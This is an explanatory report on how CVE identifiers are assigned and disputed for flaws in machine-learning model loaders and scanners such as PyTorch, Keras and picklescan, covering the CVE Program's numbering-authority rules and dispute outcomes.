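This is a weaker precedent than it first appears, because the public issue linked to the flaw was opened before PyTorch documented the limits. The GitLab Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) links the flaw to PyTorch issue 163105 and code change 163122. GitHub numbers a project's issues and proposed changes in one rising sequence, and the documentation change was number 165645. PyTorch may have added the warning partly because of this flaw.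 If so, the advisory does not show how PyTorch would treat a flaw reported after the warning.

This history is also hard to check fully, because NVD marks one of the references that GitHub supplied as broken.

*New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) describes a file whose pickle specifies a large tensor but whose accompanying data is tiny. PyTorch accepted the file even with `weights_only=True`, and the tensor could read and write far beyond its memory. This closely resembles the size mismatch in the January advisory. Inga Cherny, a researcher at the network-security company Cato Networks, reported the flaw on 23 December 2025. The vendor closed her report as "out of scope" on 29 January 2026, two days after the advisory appeared.

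The people handling the report may have reached their verdict because they thought the new limits excluded the flaw, or because they judged only whether the report qualified for a bounty. They may also have known that 2.10.0 had already fixed the problem, though "duplicate" would then have been the accurate answer. Cherny's timeline gives only the verdict, and the post does not mention CVE-2026-24747 or say which version was tested. The post says that the flaw leads to remote code execution, but its technical account stops at the memory overflow.

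Whatever the reason, two researchers reported similar failures of the same option, and one received public credit while the other was told the report was out of scope. PyTorch's current documentation describes what may go wrong, but reporters have to guess how PyTorch will classify it. PyTorch could prevent much of this confusion by adding a sentence to its policy on whether it wants private reports of memory corruption under `weights_only=True`.

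PyTorch still handled its option more openly than Google's security team handled `safe_mode` in Keras, because it published its reservations where users could find them. In both the Keras `.h5` flaw and the 2025 PyTorch flaw, the project had a working check but did not apply it to every file format. The biggest difference was that Zhou could quote PyTorch's written assurance, while Digregorio had to argue from what users would expect of a setting called `safe_mode`.

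### When the option is off

A report that a malicious file can run code with `weights_only=False` describes behaviour that PyTorch already warns about and does not promise to prevent. The same file can therefore demonstrate a vulnerability or expected behaviour, depending on the `weights_only` setting and the PyTorch version.

| How the program calls `torch.load` | Up to version 2.5.1 | From version 2.6.0 |
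|---|---|---|
| Without setting the option | Code execution is expected | Restricted loading applies, so code execution would be a flaw |
| With `weights_only=True` | Restricted loading applies, but CVE-2025-32434 defeats it | Restricted loading applies, so code execution would be a flaw |
| With `weights_only=False` | Code execution is expected | Code execution is expected |

The new default changed PyTorch's responsibilities as well as its behaviour. Before version 2.6, anyone who called `torch.load` with its default settings accepted the danger of pickle, often without knowing it. The same call now comes with a protection. Vulnerability reports should state both the PyTorch version and the `weights_only` setting, because without them readers can't tell whether the exploit bypassed a protection that PyTorch had promised.

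### Reports since January 2026

A newer report, *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize* (ez-lbz, 2026), concerns `torch.export.load`, a neighbouring function that opens models in the `.pt2` format. In March, ez-lbz told the vulnerability database VulDB that this function had no setting to enforce restricted loading, that a file's own configuration could specify unrestricted pickle, and that certain loading errors could make PyTorch fall back to it. VulDB accepted the submission two weeks later, but that does not mean PyTorch agreed with it.

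PyTorch's promise about `weights_only` does not clearly cover this case, because users of `torch.export.load` never had that option. Still, people who know that PyTorch now restricts loading by default could easily assume that all its loading functions are restricted. The submission links to a proposed code change that addresses the problem. Requiring the user's explicit consent for the fallback would be a sensible fix whether or not PyTorch regards the behaviour as a vulnerability.

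Research from the 2026 Black Hat Asia conference again involved TorchScript. Comparitech's newsletter item *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* reports that a TorchScript file reached a memory flaw despite `weights_only=True`. The researchers combined three stages into an attack on a live installation of OpenSearch, a program for searching large collections of data. The newsletter does not give the PyTorch version, so the risk to current users is unclear. If the version was earlier than 2.6.0, the attack may have used the route that PyTorch has since closed, but a successful attack on 2.6.0 or later would mean that the 2025 fix was incomplete.

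## When a CVE identifier is assigned although the maintainer objects

Maintainers who close a report as "won't fix" cannot prevent the flaw from getting a CVE identifier. In 2024 CERT/CC published one for Keras's Lambda layers although Google saw no vulnerability, and the Accelerate flaw that Hugging Face declined to fix also has one. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) decide whether to assign identifiers under the CVE Program's Operational Rules. Version 4.2.0 of the rules has applied since 25 August 2026 but does not reopen earlier assignments, so older versions still govern the 2025 Keras and PyTorch identifiers.

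The rules use "must" for a duty, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a free choice. Most rules on what counts as a vulnerability are recommendations, while the main rules on who assigns first are duties. Two CNAs can therefore disagree about whether the same model loader has a vulnerability without either breaking a rule.

### The definition, and how much a disclaimer weighs

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability has two parts, joined by a semicolon, and does not make clear whether an issue must satisfy both. The first part describes a weakness that somebody can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second describes conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". If the first part were enough, almost any program that loads a stranger's pickle file would count as vulnerable. To apply the second, a CNA must ask what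 the project led its users to expect.

A statement in SECURITY.md that models are programs is an explicit policy, and a CNA has to take it into account. But an option's name, its default setting or the behaviour of the library's other functions may imply a stricter policy that a flaw can violate. The statement is therefore evidence against a vulnerability, but it is not conclusive.

Under rule 4.1.1, if a supplier (whoever makes the product) decides that a vulnerability exists, CNAs should agree. No rule recommends the same deference when a supplier finds no vulnerability, so a CNA can take the maintainers' reasons for refusing seriously and still assign an identifier.

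### The rules that matter for a model loader

| Rule | Content | Effect on a report about a loader |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.3.2 | CNAs should treat defaults with surprising or poorly documented security behaviour as vulnerabilities | Helps a reporter whose protection silently failed |
| 4.1.3.3 | CNAs should treat defaults that enable direct exploitation as vulnerabilities | Helps when an ordinary loading call runs code |
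| 4.1.3.4 | CNAs may decide that consistently well-documented and widely known defaults are not vulnerabilities | Helps a project with a prominent warning |
| 4.1.3.5 | CNAs should not count well-documented settings that an authorised user changed | Usually excludes loading with a protection switched off |
| 4.1.6 | CNAs should not count bypasses of inherently imperfect detection or mitigation, with exceptions | May exclude ways around scanners and hardening |
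| 4.2.3 | CNAs must not decide on the type of technology alone | Machine learning gets no exemption |
| 4.2.7 | CNAs should assign whether or not a fix exists | A "won't fix" verdict is no obstacle |
| 4.4.3 | CNAs should assign if they cannot reach a clear decision | Doubt favours the reporter |

A project that relies on rule 4.1.3.4 has to show that its documentation is consistent and that the behaviour is widely known. PyTorch's policy for version 2.6.0 would have failed the first test because it excluded and recommended `weights_only` in the same section. Even if a project passes both tests, a CNA may still assign an identifier, because the rule permits but does not require it to refuse.

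Rule 4.2.3 prevents a CNA from refusing to assign an identifier simply because the product is a machine-learning library. The maintainers can still argue that their format has to describe arbitrary behaviour, since that argument is about what the product does. Loaders continue to receive identifiers. HiddenLayer's *AI Security Advisory* lists CVE-2026-79721, dated two weeks after the new rules took effect, for code execution when the model-management tool MLflow loads a malicious model.

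The rule on doubtful cases applies only when a CNA has made a reasonable effort and still cannot decide. It therefore does not help a reporter whose CNA is convinced that models are programs. The rule is meant to let people identify and discuss a "Vulnerability-like" issue, so an identifier issued under it gives little information about how dangerous the flaw is.

### First refusal

The CNA whose scope best fits a flaw must get the first opportunity to assign an identifier. In *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, the CVE Program's podcast *We Speak CVE* presented this "right of refusal" in the 2024 rules as a new concept. The responsible CNA is often the supplier, as Google was for Keras. The next step after the CNA responds depends on whether the flaw is public.

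| Answer from the responsible CNA | Flaw still private | Flaw already public |
|---|---|---|
| There is no vulnerability | The requester must use the dispute procedure | A Root must decide whether there is one |
| There is a vulnerability, but the CNA will not assign | Another CNA with suitable scope may assign, or a CNA of Last Resort can do so on request | A Root must decide |
| No answer | The CNA has a general duty to respond in good time | After 72 hours, a Root must decide |

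A CNA of Last Resort has a broad scope and can take cases that other CNAs do not take. If a Root, one of the organisations that supervise CNAs, finds that a public flaw is a vulnerability, it must direct a CNA of Last Resort or another suitable CNA to assign an identifier. The deadline is 72 hours after the Root learns that a CNA has refused to assign one. The Root can also find that there is no vulnerability.

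When a flaw is public, a CNA's advance announcement that it will not assign an identifier counts as a refusal. If a CNA had a standing policy against assigning identifiers for flaws involving untrusted models, requesters would therefore take such cases to a Root sooner, because they would not have to wait for the CNA's answer.

Getting a CVE identifier after a private refusal became easier in August. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0* had required the requester to start a dispute after any such refusal, even when both sides agreed that the flaw was real. Version 4.2.0 requires a dispute only when the refusal is based on a finding that no vulnerability exists.

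CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) have the right of first refusal to assign a CVE identifier. Volunteer maintainers who do not run a CNA lack this right and cannot veto an assignment. Another CNA should make a reasonable effort to notify them before assigning one, but a CNA of Last Resort with limited resources may skip this. Some disclosure timelines are worded as if the vendor's permission were required. For example, HiddenLayer recorded that the vendor "gives permission for a CVE to be assigned" to a 2025 Keras flaw, although the rules give a vendor's CNA only the first chance to assign one.

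Under another change in version 4.2.0, a CNA must offer a way to request an identifier without terms that restrict assignment or publication, or it can lose its right of first refusal. If a company accepts requests only through a bounty programme that requires secrecy, the requester may go to another CNA.

### Why a reporter might publish early

Suppose a researcher privately reports a flaw in a loader and the responsible CNA finds no vulnerability. While the flaw stays private, the researcher can challenge that finding only through the dispute procedure. If the researcher publishes the flaw, the same refusal means that a Root must decide, and any assignment is due within days. A researcher who mainly wants an identifier therefore has a reason to publish before there is a fix, which coordinated disclosure tries to avoid.

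The harm from publishing depends on the flaw, but the rules don't take this difference into account. Attackers learn nothing from another demonstration that pickle runs code. Publishing the Keras `.h5` flaw before the fix, however, would have given them an easy attack on people who believed `safe_mode` was protecting them.

Publication may not bring a quick answer. Daniel Stenberg mentioned in his weekly email of 12 February 2026 that a reporter had already appealed to MITRE, the organisation that runs much of the CVE Program, because curl would not issue an identifier for a bug it had fixed. According to Stenberg's *a CVE dispute*, MITRE decided in curl's favour on 24 June, more than four months after that email. One case doesn't establish how long Roots usually take, but it shows that nobody can count on forcing a decision within a week.

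The CVE Program could weaken researchers' incentive to publish first by requiring a Root to review private refusals within the same time. Roots would then have more cases to judge and would need secure ways to handle details of unfixed flaws, but that seems better than leaving the incentive in place.

### CVE-2025-9905 under the rules

After the Keras maintainers accepted the `.h5` flaw, Google's CNA had good reason to assign CVE-2025-9905 under the rule on agreeing with suppliers, even though Google's reward panel had refused the report. The record MITRE published is not tagged as disputed. Google reserved the number on 3 September 2025, about six seconds before it reserved the number for the researchers' other Keras flaw (CVE Program, *CVE-2025-9906*, 2025). Google's staff probably processed the two together as routine work.

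It is harder to say what should have happened if the maintainers had refused too, but several rules in version 4.2.0 support assigning an identifier. With the default settings, an ordinary call to `load_model` ran code from an `.h5` file, so an attacker could exploit the flaw directly. `safe_mode` also failed silently, which surprised the security researchers Digregorio consulted.

The main argument against an identifier is that the documentation quoted by OSV limited the option to the newer format. One sentence in a function's documentation is weak evidence that the gap was widely known. A CNA that thinks developers should read a security option's documentation could still give that sentence more weight. The rules give no way to measure surprise or public knowledge.

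Google could also have cited the rule about imperfect mitigations, since it considered a reliable `safe_mode` infeasible in Python. But that rule has an exception for a specific vulnerability in the implementation, and a setting that never reached the `.h5` loader fits that exception well. Google's objection would be stronger for CVE-2025-8747, in which a model file reused one of Keras's own functions, but even there a CNA could point to a specific function the loader should have blocked.

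### A plain pickle load

When a program calls Python's ordinary pickle loader on a malicious file, the case for assigning a CVE identifier to Python is weak. The danger is well documented and widely known, the person loading the file uses the function as documented, and the attacker does not get around any protection. A reporter could cite the rule on defaults that enable direct exploitation, but the call has no safe mode that Python's developers chose to leave off, so it is doubtful that this is a default setting. Rule 4.2.14 addresses the separate question of whether a program that passes strangers' files to pickle has a vulnerability of its own.

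PyTorch before version 2.6 is harder to decide, because `weights_only` existed but was off by default. Version 4.1.0 of the CNA rules recommended that CNAs treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities. Version 4.2.0 allows an exception for well-known defaults that the project documents consistently, which gives maintainers of such a library more room to refuse a CVE identifier. The exception would still be hard to claim for PyTorch, because many `torch.load` users had probably never read about pickle.

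PyTorch's later change of default also leaves open whether the old default was a vulnerability. If a supplier changes a default to address a vulnerability, CNAs should agree that there was one. But PyTorch described its change as a security improvement without calling the old default a vulnerability, so a CNA would have to decide whether the change implied that it was.

Rule 4.1.13 lets CNAs recognise new vulnerabilities when attitudes change, as they did towards unencrypted network protocols. As more libraries restrict loading by default, a CNA could reasonably conclude that an unrestricted default is no longer acceptable.

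### Picklescan and imperfect detection

Picklescan scans pickle files for suspicious actions. It relies partly on a list of dangerous functions, so an attacker can look for one that is missing. The scanner does not protect anyone who ignores its result, and a malicious file that gets past it does harm only when somebody loads it.

The current rule excludes bypasses of "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or the implementation has a specific vulnerability. CVE-2026-53875 is a clear example of the second exception. GitLab's *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (2026) explains that picklescan and PyTorch used different methods to read a number that identifies the file type, so PyTorch could accept a file that picklescan failed to recognise. The developers could fix this without having to foresee every dangerous function.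 OSV's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025) describes a comparable parsing error in picklescan and another scanner, modelscan, but lists no CVE identifier.

Gaps in the list are harder to reconcile with the rule. OSV's *GHSA-hgrh-qx5j-jfwx* (2025) reports that the list omitted a standard Python function for starting other programs. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-71369* (2026) covers a PyTorch function that picklescan also missed. releasealert.dev's *CVE-2026-53872* describes a file that could read private data and send it elsewhere, because the list concentrated on functions that run code. Any such list will have gaps, which is presumably what "inherently imperfect" means. A CNA could answer that such lists are fundamentally ineffective, but the exception would then allow identifiers for almost every scanner bypass.

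CVE-2026-53874 falls between these cases. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-53874* (2026), a file could hide a call to Python's function for evaluating text as code from picklescan by nesting the call inside other objects. A CNA might treat this as a mistake in how picklescan traced the call, or as just another evasion of a tool that cannot catch everything.

The CVE identifiers published in June and July 2026 came under the older rule, which made an exception if a product "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so". That exception fits cases where a scanner misses a hidden call to a function it already looks for. CNAs also assigned identifiers when the function was missing from the scanner's list, although the exception fits those cases much less well.

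The maintainers' attitude better explains some of these decisions. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-53875* links that identifier to an advisory from the picklescan project, so the CNA could rely on the supplier's view that the flaw was a vulnerability. If the recommendation on the supplier's view conflicts with the one on imperfect detection, the rules do not specify which takes precedence. As a result, maintainers who openly acknowledge their scanner's gaps may receive more CVE identifiers than those who dismiss them, and a simple count would make their scanner look less secure.

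Severity scores are just as poor a guide. The record for CVE-2026-53874 gives a score of 9.3 out of 10, on the assumption that the attack needs no user action. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50469 · Picklescan · Picklescan* (2026) gives CVE-2026-53875 a score of 7.1, which allows for some user action. In both cases the code runs only after a person or program loads the file, so the gap between the scores reflects how the flaws were scored more than how dangerous they are.

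### The CNAs that handle these libraries

If maintainers reject a reported flaw, different CNAs will treat the reporter very differently. The incentives in the table are partly inferred from each organisation's role.

| CNA | Scope or usual route | Incentive when maintainers object |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Projects in its scope, including Keras | To stay consistent with its own security team, or to follow the maintainers |
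| GitHub | Requests that maintainers make through an advisory | To keep the maintainers' cooperation |
| Huntr | Reports on its bounty platform | To satisfy researchers without alienating maintainers |
| VulDB | Submissions from anyone, after contact with the responsible CNA | To make its database more complete |
| VulnCheck | Flaws it observes, discovers or receives | To supply identifiers that its customers want |
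| MITRE | CNA of Last Resort, as well as a Top-Level Root | To fill gaps with limited resources |

GitHub offers little help to a reporter whose finding the maintainer has rejected. According to GitHub's *Repository security advisories*, only people with administrator rights to an advisory can request a CVE identifier, and GitHub cannot assign one if another CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) covers the project. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) reports almost 4,000 requests in May and an assignment rate of 91 to 94%. The maintainers who make these requests have usually accepted the flaw already, so the high rate does not show that GitHub would side with reporters in a disagreement.

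One commenter on GitHub suggested barring other CNAs by default from filing CVEs for projects hosted there, with exceptions for arbitration and unmaintained projects. This would protect volunteers from poor CVE records but leave reporters with few options when an active maintainer refuses a serious report.

Huntr's power to overrule maintainers is of little help now that its open-source programme has closed.

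Anyone with a finding can submit it to VulDB. In *CVE Numbering Authority*, VulDB describes contacting the responsible CNA as the first step and asks submitters for any reply they have already received from another CNA. It also promises to give reasons when it declines to assign an identifier. These practices reduce the risk that a reporter will try different CNAs until one agrees, but they depend on the reporter mentioning the earlier refusal.

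MITRE can take cases that other CNAs leave, but it may be slow to answer. In *How to request CVE numbers?*, Freeman (2026) suggested VulnCheck to a maintainer of OpenWrt, an operating system for routers, who had waited two weeks for MITRE to respond. Garrity's *Helping Improve and Scale the CVE Ecosystem* says that VulnCheck assigns identifiers to flaws reported to it and coordinates disclosure for researchers free of charge. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (jgamblin, 2026) reports that VulnCheck published 837 CVEs between January and April 2026, up from 26 in the same months of 2025, while MITRE's number fell by 29%. Commercial CNAs are becoming a more important route for rejected reporters, and they have more to gain from issuing identifiers than volunteer projects have from receiving them.

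Companies that build advanced AI may soon join this group. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let them assign identifiers for flaws they find in other people's software. If the supplier is not a CNA, they can publish 72 hours after contacting it, unless another CNA has already done so. But they must not assign an identifier when a flaw is reachable only in an installation that is unsupported or has little practical relevance. A clear policy against loading untrusted models could therefore matter more to these companies than to other CNAs. The maintainer would still have to show that loading such models is rare in practice, which is difficult for a library people use with public model hubs.

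### A GitHub advisory is not a CVE record

A GitHub repository advisory is a page that maintainers publish about a flaw in their project. Its identifier begins with GHSA. A CVE record is an entry in the CVE Program's catalogue that a CNA writes and publishes. When maintainers request a CVE identifier through an advisory, GitHub reserves the number and publishes the record after the advisory becomes public.

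Many advisories never get a CVE record because nobody asks for one. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) describes an extreme case. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, published more than 200 advisories in about three weeks. VulnCheck tried to claim 170 that had no CVE identifier, although one maintainer had told it, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks." MITRE rejected the bulk claim because the procedure is meant for individual vulnerabilities. Each flaw could still receive an identifier by other routes, so the maintainer's preference did not settle whether it would get one.

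GitHub may also decline a request for a technical reason. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24402 REJECTED* (2026) describes a case in which GitHub refused to issue an identifier because the advisory covered more than one vulnerability. The maintainers could split the advisory and ask again. A missing identifier therefore does not prove that a CNA judged the flaw harmless.

A CVE record can exist without an advisory from the maintainers. It needs at least one public reference that describes the flaw, but a researcher or coordinator can write it, as the Zero Day Initiative did for Accelerate. Maintainers who refuse to publish anything leave others to describe their software to the public. GitHub's *Removing the stigma of a CVE* advises maintainers to publish their own advisory and, if they consider the risk very low, to explain why. For a model loader, the advisory could tell users which behaviour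 is intended and which files they should not open.

The Keras `.h5` flaw briefly had two entries in the public database. One was the maintainers' advisory, and the other appeared the same day with the wording of Google's CVE record. GitLab's *GHSA-77wq-646f-jrm2* (2025) shows that the second was later withdrawn as a duplicate.

The difference matters to users because, as Gooding points out, many companies' scanners check only for CVE identifiers. GitHub's own alerts depend on advisories that its staff have reviewed. Gooding cites research that found GitHub had reviewed only about 8% of more than 288,000 advisories. That figure exaggerates the number of missed warnings because, as GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* explains, staff have looked at most of the "unreviewed" entries and found that they affect no package in the systems GitHub supports.

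Delays are a more concrete problem. The advisory for the picklescan flaw involving PyTorch's file marker appeared on 18 February 2026, and its CVE identifier followed on 17 June. During those four months, a company that tracked only CVEs could have kept using the vulnerable scanner without receiving an alert.

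## How disputes over a CVE record end

Maintainers who could not prevent a CVE record can still dispute it after publication. According to MITRE, this is more common than a dispute before publication and can happen because the supplier had no process for handling security reports or because communication broke down. Most disputed records stay in the catalogue with a note of the disagreement, as several of the best-known pickle records have.

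### Who may dispute a record, and why

The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* let anyone dispute the content of a record, the assignment of an identifier or a finding that a vulnerability exists. CNAs should first try to settle the matter informally. If that fails, the dispute must follow a separate policy, which the CVE Program (2022) first issued on 22 September 2022. Version 2.0 of the policy took effect on 2 July 2025, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules*.

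Minutes from July 2024 record that the Board had never formally approved the first version of the policy (CVE Board, 2024). The policy's highest authority, the Council of Roots, was not yet an official body.

Version 1.0 gave three examples of grounds for a dispute:

- The record is inaccurate. For instance, a researcher reports a flaw, the maintainers reply that the software works as intended, and nobody has enough evidence to prove either view.
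- The record contains too little information for others to reproduce the flaw.
- The original report demonstrates a bug, but people disagree about whether it is a vulnerability. In this case the record can carry the disputed tag from the day it appears.

The policy also stated that a patch does not prove a vulnerability existed. This protects maintainers who want to improve a loader without conceding that the old behaviour was a flaw.

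Disputes about model loaders most closely resemble the third example because they usually concern what the project should have prevented. Further testing cannot settle that question, so these disputes are more likely to last than disputes about which versions are affected.

### From the CNA to the Council of Roots

Under version 1.0, a dispute began with the CNA responsible for the record and could rise through three higher levels:

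1. The person disputing the record sent the CNA a written argument with evidence, such as engineering findings or the project's security policy.
2. The CNA acknowledged it within three business days.
3. The CNA consulted the people involved, applied the CNA rules and decided within five more business days. It could ask for more time, but if the extension exceeded 15 business days, either side could involve the Root.
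4. If the CNA accepted the argument, it changed the record. If it refused, or if its change did not satisfy the person who complained, that person could go to the Root, which repeated the procedure.
5. The next appeal went to the Top-Level Root.
6. The Council of Roots could then choose to take the case, and its decision was final. If it declined, the Top-Level Root's decision stood.

If a CNA refused to add a valid objection to a CVE record, the CVE Program waited until the appeals had ended and then had a CNA of Last Resort add the disputed tag and the reasons for it.

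Under these deadlines, a simple case could pass through one level in eight business days. The dispute over curl's refusal to assign an identifier took 134 days. Daniel Stenberg writes that MITRE asked for the project's reasons in February, May and June, and that curl sent much the same answer each time, with a link to the same public discussion. Version 2.0 may set different deadlines, but it would still help maintainers to keep a written explanation ready to resend.

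Other disputes over an unassigned identifier end in the reporter's favor. Minutes of the CVE Board describe one in which a second CNA challenged a vendor's CNA on a researcher's behalf and eventually published the record itself. If the vendor's CNA still refuses to assign the identifier after the reporter wins, MITRE handles the case as an ordinary request, with no priority over its other pending submissions.

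### The possible outcomes

A dispute over a published record can end in four ways.

| Outcome | What happens to the record | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | Nothing | The objection failed, or the person who made it gave up |
| Changed | The CNA corrects details such as the affected versions | The flaw still counts as a vulnerability |
| Tagged as disputed | The record stays published, with a tag and an explanation | Somebody with a credible argument disagrees |
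| Rejected | The number remains, but the CNA withdraws the record and must explain why | The flaw may not exist, or it may have another number |

A disputed CVE record stays published with a "disputed" tag, whereas a rejected record is no longer in the published state. We Speak CVE's *CVE Records States and Tags* explains that the tag can be temporary or indefinite. Before the tag existed, the Program put the word "DISPUTED" at the start of a record's description and a short note at the end. The CVE Program's older *Process to Correct Counting Issues* justified this practice by saying that "one person's vulnerability is another person's security hardening opportunity". The argument over Keras's `safe_mode` is a disagreement of this kind.

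The rules do not specify when a CNA should tag a record as disputed and when it should reject it. VulDB tags an entry if the objection is reasonable and rejects it if the entry is entirely wrong. A participant in the mailing-list thread *Questionable CVE's reported against dnsmasq*, which includes a message from Sampaio (2025), asked VulDB to mark three records about dnsmasq, a small network server, as disputed. VulDB instead rejected all three, a better result for the maintainers.

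In an earlier case described on Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, MITRE kept a record published as disputed although the curl project wanted it rejected. MITRE thought the bug deserved an identifier. It also worried that if the project took over the record and rejected it, the reporter would appeal and the public would be confused. The second reason is weak, because the chance of an appeal has no bearing on whether the bug is a vulnerability.

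Some people in the CVE Program want to end permanent disputes. In a discussion recorded in CVE Board minutes, someone suggested that a group with several perspectives should make final decisions, while others thought it more useful to give readers both views. Giving both views seems better for model loaders. Whoever made a final decision would have to settle how much care a library owes its users, and people who load only their own files need a different answer from people who download models from strangers.

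### How many records people dispute

Tod Beardsley, a CVE Board member, counted disputed and rejected records on 7 January 2026 from the history of the CVE Program's public database. The table gives his results from runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) by the year in each identifier. The last column is the share of records in the two preceding columns that remained disputed.

| Year in identifier | All records | Still disputed | Rejected after a dispute | Share still disputed |
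|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 126 | 17 | 88% |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 105 | 82 | 56% |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 120 | 18 | 87% |

runZero reports that "about 85%" of disputed records survive, which is roughly right for 2025 and 2023 but far too high for 2024. Over the three years together, 351 records were still disputed and 117 had been rejected, so three-quarters survived. The post calls 2024 an outlier without explaining it. One large batch of rejections could have this effect, since the numbers are so small.

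These percentages do not measure how often a maintainer wins, because the count leaves out objections that a CNA turned down without adding a tag and records that lost the tag after the parties agreed. Records from 2025 also had less time to go through an appeal.

Disputes are rare. In January, about three in every thousand records from these years carried the tag. Beardsley suggests that most records may be acceptable, or that the process may be so tedious that only very annoyed people use it. The curl case somewhat supports the second explanation, and a volunteer maintainer without a CNA has even less reason to spend months on an appeal.

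Rejection after publication is also unusual. Of the 1,648 rejected records from 2025, 1,545 had never been published, and CNAs had cancelled those numbers mostly as routine housekeeping. The other 103 were rejected after publication, which is the outcome a maintainer wants when asking for a record to be removed altogether. They include the 18 that people had disputed first.

### Disputed records about pickle

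The "intended behaviour" argument appears in four older records about Python's pickle format, two concerning files and two concerning messages between machines that train a model together.

| Record | What runs the code | Objection | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-6446, NumPy | `numpy.load` opens a file containing pickled Python objects | The behaviour may have legitimate uses with trusted, authenticated sources | NumPy turned pickle loading off by default |
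| CVE-2020-13092, scikit-learn | `joblib.load` opens a pickled model | The documentation calls the function unsafe, so using it safely is the user's responsibility | The function still loads pickle, and scikit-learn's documentation describes safer formats |
| CVE-2024-48063, PyTorch | `RemoteModule` accepts pickled data from another machine | This is intended in PyTorch's distributed computing | PyTorch still tells users to protect the network |
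| CVE-2024-7804, PyTorch | The remote-call framework unpickles functions sent by other machines | PyTorch intends its distributed features only for internal communication | GitHub withdrew its advisory |

The NumPy case is the most useful for a maintainer deciding what to do. The CVE Program never ruled against the defence of pickle loading in the record's note, but NumPy changed its code anyway. About three months after the record appeared, version 1.16.3 (April 2019) made `numpy.load` reject pickled objects unless the calling program explicitly allows them. The release notes cited the CVE identifier as the reason.

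The change broke programs that relied on the old default, as PyTorch's change did six years later. Most users lost nothing, because most NumPy files contain plain arrays of numbers, which don't need pickle. The objection in the record is true, since some people do need to load Python objects from files they trust, but that is a reason to keep the feature available rather than to leave it on for everyone.

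The record is also out of date. It lists NumPy 1.16.0 and earlier as affected, although 1.16.1 and 1.16.2 kept the old default. The note omits NumPy's later change to that default, so someone who reads only the record could conclude that the project had dismissed the problem.

In the scikit-learn case, the objection was stronger, and it prevailed in practice. Joblib is a separate library, its documentation warns about untrusted files, and its loader has no restricted mode for an attacker to bypass. If `joblib.load` stopped running pickle code, it could no longer restore ordinary saved models. The better remedy was a different format, which Skops later provided. The record still lists scikit-learn as the affected product, so it can trigger an alert for a program that never calls `joblib.load`.

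The two PyTorch records concern the network, not saved models. In distributed training, machines send each other instructions to run, so any machine that joins the group can run code on the others by design. PyTorch asks users in its security policy to keep outsiders off that network. An attacker who has already joined can do little with the pickle flaw that the framework doesn't already allow, so the objections to these two records are the strongest of the four.

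GitHub withdrew its advisory for CVE-2024-7804, but the withdrawal affects only GitHub's own alerts. A scanner that follows the separate CVE record can still report the flaw.

The notes on the NumPy and scikit-learn records attribute the objection to "third parties", and the note on CVE-2024-48063 refers to several unnamed parties, so readers cannot tell whether the maintainers objected. The dispute policy allows outsiders to object if they have a valid argument, but users could judge much better whether to expect a fix if they knew the objection came from the maintainers.

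### Ray and the trusted network

CVE-2023-48022 is a good example of what can happen after a vendor replies that a behaviour is intended. It concerns Ray, a program for spreading AI work across many machines, rather than a model loader. Ray's interface for submitting jobs did not require a password, so anyone who could reach it over a network could run commands on the machines.

Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed the record. It argued that Ray's documentation tells users to run the software only in a strictly controlled network, where everyone with access is supposed to be able to submit jobs. This was an accurate description of the design, and a user who followed the advice would not have been open to attack from the internet.

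Many users did not follow it. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray servers for about seven months, stealing passwords and keys and using the machines to mine cryptocurrency. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, in which attackers used Ray's own job system to spread from one group of machines to another. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, not all of which were necessarily compromised.

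After the first attacks, Anyscale released a tool that checks whether a Ray installation is exposed. Ray 2.52.0 later added token authentication, which requires anyone submitting a job to provide a secret value. This was optional at first. The note on the CVE record mentions the new option but retains Anyscale's objection, so the company improved the product without accepting that the original design was a vulnerability.

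Oligo also found that the dispute had reduced the number of warnings, because many scanning tools did not report disputed flaws. The vendor's argument was about who was responsible, not whether the flaw was dangerous, but the tools omitted it as if it were harmless. Some companies that had exposed their servers by mistake therefore never received an alert that might have made them check.

Ray differs from model loaders in two ways. An administrator can find out fairly easily whether a Ray server is open to the internet, but few people can tell whether a stranger's model file is safe, so the advice to "use it only with trusted input" is harder to follow for a loader. However, large-scale attacks are harder with malicious models, because the attacker has to wait for somebody to open the file. Attackers could search for Ray servers and break into them without any action by the victim.

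### What scanners and databases do with the result

Members of the CVE Program must display a record's disputed status and the explanation for it. Companies outside the Program do not have to, and even a member's customers may see only a list of CVE numbers and severity scores. Some scanners leave out disputed flaws, as Oligo found with Ray, while others report them like any other vulnerability.

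The second kind of tool can put heavy pressure on maintainers. JFrog describes CVE-2023-42282, a flaw rated critical in `ip`, a small JavaScript package that checks whether a network address is private. The maintainer called the flaw's security impact "rather dubious", asked for the record to be disputed and archived the project. Other developers then described programs in which the bug could cause real harm. The risk depended on whether a program passed addresses from strangers to the package, so neither the rating nor the maintainer's reply was a reliable guide to it. The risk of `joblib.load` likewise depends on whether a program gives it files from strangers.

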